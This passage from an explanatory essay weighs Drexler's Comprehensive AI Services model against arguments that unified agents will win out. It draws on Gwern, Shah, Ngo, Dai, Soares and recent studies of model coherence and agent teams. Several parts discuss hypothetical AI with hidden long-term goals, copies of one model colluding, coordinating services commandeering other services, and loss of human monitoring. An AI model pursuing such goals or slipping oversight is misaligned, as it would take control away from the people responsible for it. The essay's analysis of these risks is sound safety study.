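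Losses could also make a group more coherent without any bargain. Commenters on Shah's post discussed a pretend stock market for high-school students who don't care about the money and only want prices to show their favorite funny numbers. Their trades would leave easy profits for others. One commenter noted that the students would soon run out of money, and more consistent traders would then dominate the market. The market would still have many traders, each with their own account.

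### Services trained together

Developers could remove conflicts among services by training them together. In the comments on Shah's summary of Drexler's report, a reader called jvmncs described a language service that several other services use, including text classifiers, a keyboard auto-corrector and a translator. Each sends information about its errors back to the language service, which adjusts to help them all. jvmncs conjectured that if developers can represent a whole network of services as one computation of this kind and train it end to end, the network is equivalent to some utility-maximizing agent.

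The conjecture is trivial if read literally, because every system is equivalent to some utility maximizer. A more interesting version, which has some merit, is that the network will act as one agent pursuing its training objective. Training would typically reduce a weighted sum of the services' errors, which has the same form as Harsanyi's formula. If developers trained the two price-cutting services on the sum of their scores, the services would have an incentive to keep their prices up. Joint training can therefore remove the separate interests that Drexler's argument about groups depends on.

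A network trained jointly to minimize the sum of errors in classification, spelling and translation still has a narrow objective, and it could do well without long-term planning. Joint training is more worrying if the shared objective is broad and long-term, such as a company's future revenue. Even then, a network that scored well in training might pursue something else after deployment.

The same reader doubted that every system of services would fit the description, since services can create new services, and expected a range of designs between separate parts and full joint training. Shah broadly agreed. He thought the main problem would be that the shared representation would become more specialized, until people could no longer understand what the services pass to one another. This would weaken one of the safeguards in Drexler's model, people's ability to monitor services through clearly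 defined channels of communication.

### Measurements of coherence in models

Researchers have begun to measure how coherent AI models are. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models which of two described states of the world they would prefer. They used 500 outcomes, which make 124,750 possible pairs, and showed each pair they tested in both orders because models sometimes favor whichever option comes first. They then looked for a set of utilities that would predict the answers.

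Larger models gave more consistent answers. For the largest, the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle, like the apples, bananas and cherries, fell below 1 percent, compared with 25 percent for a model answering at random. On open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

These utilities are over states of the world, so the result goes beyond the trivial kind of coherence that Shah described. It is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that training produces ranked preferences. But a model that consistently says it prefers one outcome may do little to bring it about, and the models gave up nothing by answering these questions.

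In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues ran models on the same tasks many times and separated errors that recurred from errors that varied between runs. A model that always makes the same wrong choice might be pursuing the wrong goal, but it is harder to attribute any goal to a model that fails differently each time. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variation. Larger models were more coherent in some settings and less so in others.

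Both studies tested single models. A comparable test of Drexler's claim would offer a series of trades to a collection of services with different clients. It would then check whether one set of utilities over outcomes predicted the collection's choices better than the separate tasks of its members did.

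## Do unified agents outcompete systems of services?

Even if nothing forces a collection of services to become one maximizer, companies might still build unified agents because they work better or cost less. Drexler disagrees in section 12 of his report, titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value". The best-known case for agents, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is older than the report and was online by August 2017. In it, Gwern, a pseudonymous independent writer, argues that AI systems that act for themselves will beat systems that only advise people.

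Gwern was answering Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed "tool AI" as a safer kind of system. A tool in Karnofsky's sense, such as Google Maps, his example, calculates which action would do best by some measure and shows the result to a person, while an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* dates his critique to 2012 and quotes his view that tool AI should be "our default picture of how AGI will work".

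Some of Drexler's services are not tools in this sense. A self-driving car, for example, makes each turn without human approval. Gwern's essay now lists Drexler's report among its links, with a one-line description but no rebuttal, so we have to work out which of the essay's arguments apply to services.

"Agent" can mean a system that acts autonomously or a single system that maximizes one utility function. Gwern mostly argues for autonomy. Drexler's logical claim is about maximizers, and his model readily allows autonomous systems.

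### The cost of waiting for people

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to dominate the total time. Suppose a trading decision takes two seconds, one for the software and one for the person who approves it. The table shows what happens as the software improves.

| Software's time | Total time with the person | Speedup so far | Further speedup from removing the person |
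|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 seconds | none | 2 times |
| 0.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 1.8 times | 11 times |
| 0.01 seconds | 1.01 seconds | 1.98 times | 101 times |

If a person accounts for half the delay in a process, faster software can at most double its speed. The faster the software becomes, the more there is to gain from removing that person.

People can also become a source of errors. In "advanced chess", where each player uses a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Gwern writes that from around 2007, players increasingly won because a human opponent made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

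None of this counts against a trading service that acts alone, with a fixed budget, until the market closes. Removing the person makes the service autonomous but does not merge it with other services or give it a longer-term goal. In Shah's summary of CAIS, services handle tasks that need quick reactions, and basic AI research can continue without people in the loop, while people keep making the important strategic decisions.

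The argument does apply to CAIS for those decisions, because Drexler relies on people to review plans. He argues in section 27 that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategy over to AI systems. A week's review matters less for a decision a company makes once a year than for one it makes every hour. But Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), thought that companies would stop employing chief executives who could no longer improve on an AI system's advice. He expected the narrow systems to merge into one that makes all the decisions, perhaps with a goal like "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

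### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent, because a system learns faster if it can choose its own data and decide how to use its computing time. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, at which a vaccine spoils. If it tests samples at random temperatures, it will need on the order of a thousand tests to find it to within a tenth of a degree. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it will need ten, because each test halves the range. In simple problems like this, choosing each test based on earlier results reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

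Neural networks can make similar choices. Many use attention mechanisms to concentrate computation on the most relevant parts of the input, and some can vary how long they work on a problem. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves. It then played against itself, exploring positions outside its collection of human games, and went from professional to superhuman strength.

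These are good reasons to build systems that make choices, but the laboratory's software needs no goal beyond finding one temperature. Gwern and Drexler both cite a 2016 paper in which Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used reinforcement learning to design neural networks. Gwern uses it as an example of the value of agency, and Drexler as an example of automated AI development.

Another of Gwern's examples fits Drexler's view less well. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video a person would watch with one that learned from the later effects of its recommendations. A researcher who led the work called the change YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said the new system could lead users "toward a different state". The system still provided a bounded service, recommending videos, but its owner had a commercial reason to make it account for longer-term effects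 and change people's habits.

Gwern also gives a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can behave like a tool by only answering questions, so it can match a tool when other actions are useless and beat it when they help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses. Gwern admits that someone could accept the proof and still think that the best tools and the best agents are equally intelligent. He also concedes that the more flexible systems are harder to build and may need far more computation to train.

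The proof is a weak argument against CAIS, because services can include agents. We could equally argue that a pool of services that can build any agent can match any agent. A company can't use either argument to work out which system is cheaper or more reliable.

### One system trained end to end

Shah objected to CAIS because he expected a single AGI agent to outperform a system of services at most tasks once somebody could build one. He wrote that end-to-end training had beaten structured approaches in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be doing the same in robotics. He still expected services to come first, because structured systems tend to need less computation.

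Ngo argued that people don't understand thinking well enough to know how best to divide it up, so systems will do better if training determines the divisions. When he wrote his comments on CAIS, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on a lot of other knowledge. He could not see how one service for understanding ideas and another for writing essays would divide that work between them. He didn't object to modules in general, but he thought a system would be very uncompetitive if all its modules and the connections between them had to make sense to people.

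In section 17 of his report, Drexler asks what it would mean to train a fully general system end to end. To train one system to drive cars, hold conversations and do AI research, developers would need inputs, outputs and a training objective that suit all three. Researchers were still struggling to transfer learning between similar video games, so he saw little reason to expect that training such different tasks together would help. He also thought components could learn from wider experience than any one task provides. Children seldom chase balls into the road, so a system trained only on roads might handle this badly. But children often chase balls in playgrounds, and a component that predicts human behavior could learn from watching them there.

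Drexler argues in section 12 that customers want things like a drive, a proof or a spacecraft design, none of which requires every ability that an AI system could have. He adds in section 13 that a unified agent would need the same abilities as the services, plus some way to coordinate them, all inside one self-modifying system. He thinks people imagine that a unified agent would be simpler because they picture a box and don't ask what is in it. In an email that Shah published, Drexler called this "an illusion of simplicity".

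However, hidden complexity can make a system hard to explain without making it hard to build. A developer can train a neural network without designing the mechanism it learns. OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report, and later models learned translation, programming and conversation in a single network. In 2023 Drexler accepted that language models had significantly weakened his argument about complexity, though not decisively. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he writes that he "had no idea" how strong and general language models could become.

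Shah was largely right about integration, but an integrated system need not be a maximizer. After his emails with Drexler, Shah treated integration and maximization as separate questions. He still expected integrated systems to replace modular ones gradually, as computation and data allowed. But he thought it reasonable to predict that the integrated systems would specialize in bounded tasks and not search broadly for long-term plans. His remaining worry was that training might produce an optimizer inside the system.

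### Assembling an agent from services

Even if services come first, somebody might use them to build an agent almost immediately. Wei Dai raised this objection to section 32 of the report, where Drexler argues that people could use superintelligent services to prepare defenses before dangerous agents appear. Dai asked why there would be any time to prepare. Somebody in a hurry could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give the result access to the internet.

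Shah suggested that Drexler would not expect such an agent to be much more capable than the services. Dai replied that Drexler would then have no need to discuss special defenses against agents at such length. Dai had looked through Drexler's report for a reason connecting the services would be hard and found only the requirement that everything be part of "a single, autonomous, self-modifying agent". He could not see why this would add much complexity.

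Shah thought that Drexler would not count Dai's assembly as an AGI agent. Nobody has trained it as a whole toward one long-term goal, and its behavior depends on the task someone gives the planner. As with the cancer plan, people could inspect its plans before carrying them out, but a developer in a hurry might skip this. Shah agreed that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

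Drexler concedes that people could build an AGI agent from services, and he thinks somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it. His forecast is therefore about whether services or agents come first and which are more useful. McCluskey, who is sympathetic to CAIS, thought one of its weakest parts was the assumption that fairly responsible organizations would develop these services well before anyone else had equally powerful AI.

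The long-running agents that companies now deploy support Dai's claim that assembling services into an agent would be easy. But most of them work on tasks people give them, and are much more limited than the agent Drexler was worried about.

### Which service contains the danger?

In 2022, Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posed a dilemma to an "Imaginary Eric", warning that he might be misrepresenting the real Eric Drexler. If developers divide AI into separate services, he wrote, they may fail to capture "the heart of intelligence", and the services will be irrelevant. If they do capture it, one of the services will contain enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Soares also expected undivided systems to improve so fast that they would end the world before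 people with narrow services could prevent it.

Drexler has never said that services must be weak, so he can accept that one might be highly intelligent. He would deny that its intelligence gives it goals of its own. Soares thinks that a system's abilities can suddenly extend to many new areas while its trained goals do not, and that a label such as "planning service" would not prevent this. But in his dilemma, Soares assumes that the most capable service would have this problem, without giving Drexler an independent reason to believe so.

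Soares's objection is more persuasive about where to look for danger. Ngo pointed to the service that combines the others to perform new tasks. It would need to understand the world broadly and work for long periods to carry out and monitor complex plans. If this service had a goal, it could use all the others to pursue it. Drexler later warned in *Orchestrating Intelligence* of a similar danger, that a model specialized in coordination could direct enormous AI resources with minimal capabilities of its own.

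### One general model in many roles

By 2023, some readers who admired Drexler's report thought it needed an update because of foundation models. Developers train these large models once on very broad data and then adapt them to many tasks, whereas many readers had pictured CAIS as a world in which developers train a new model from scratch for each task.

Suppose a separate model for each task costs $100 million, while a foundation model costs $1 billion plus $1 million for each task it is adapted to. For five tasks, separate models cost $500 million and the foundation model costs $1.005 billion. For a hundred tasks, separate models cost $10 billion and the foundation model costs $1.1 billion. The foundation model is therefore much cheaper for a company that wants to automate many tasks.

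Developers may still specialize the adapted models, because large models are expensive to run. A translation service can probably use a much smaller model than a system that helps run a company. But a few developers would supply the models underlying most services, and a fault in one could spread to everything built on it.

Some of Drexler's critics think AI has come much closer to being a single entity than he predicted. Copies of one model share what they learned in training and have largely the same values, and an upgrade can change them all at once. The critics see little reason to expect the copies to form rival factions.

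Services can be copies of the same model without sharing a plan. Two copies of a chess program each try to beat the other, and two copies of a language model can argue opposite sides of a lawsuit. But using the same model throughout makes a hidden goal more dangerous, because if training gave the model one, every copy would probably have it. The copies would also lack the diversity that Drexler relies on to prevent collusion.

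### Specialists and coordinators

Drexler now argues that a general model can be one specialist among many. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he expects large models to understand requests, keep track of context and coordinate smaller models that know more about particular fields.

Drexler's economic argument starts from the computation needed to train a model, which is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of text used to train it. Developers get the best results by increasing both together, so a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computation to train. The computation for one model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. Together, the smaller models would have 10 or 100 times as many parameters as the large one.

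This probably overstates the advantage, because every small model has to use some of its capacity to learn language and general facts that the others also learn. Drexler admits that specialization also requires expert knowledge, suitable data and coordination, but he thinks AI assistance is reducing these requirements.

One of Drexler's examples is Biomni, a biomedical research system from a Stanford group. It uses a language model to coordinate 150 specialized tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. He sees Biomni as a collection of specialists, but one could also describe it as a single agent with a large toolbox. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that systems with many components have become dominant, and that "agentic" workflows organize work on particular tasks. This description fits the way companies use these systems, but it doesn't show whether several agents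 work better than one.

### Comparing teams with single agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 configurations, using standard tools and matched limits on how much text the models could process. On financial analysis, where agents could work on different parts at the same time, a team with a central coordinator did 80.9 percent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent.

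Teams of agents helped little, or did harm, once a single agent succeeded about 45 percent of the time. Compared with a single agent, teams whose agents worked independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them by a factor of 4.4.

The financial results support Drexler's view that dividing work among specialists can be efficient, and the planning results support Ngo's view that some tasks divide badly. The 45 percent threshold suggests that a better model can make a team unnecessary on a task of fixed difficulty, although people may then give teams harder tasks. But the experiment compared only ways of dividing up work toward one shared result, so it didn't test whether a system with a broad, long-term goal would beat services with separate clients.

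A much larger team worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found a solution in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. If all the agents ran the whole time, they did about 100 years of work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

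This was a major success for autonomous agents, but it wasn't a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show that a single agent would have done worse with the same computing power. The team's shared objective makes it look more like one agent than a market of competing services. However, that objective was to find a proof, and a computer could check whether the agents had found one.

Ngo's forecast was instead about agents that maximize without limit. He expected them to overtake services eventually, because they would have a more efficient internal structure and put more effort into improving themselves. To test that, we would have to compare a system with an open-ended goal to bounded services with similar abilities and resources.
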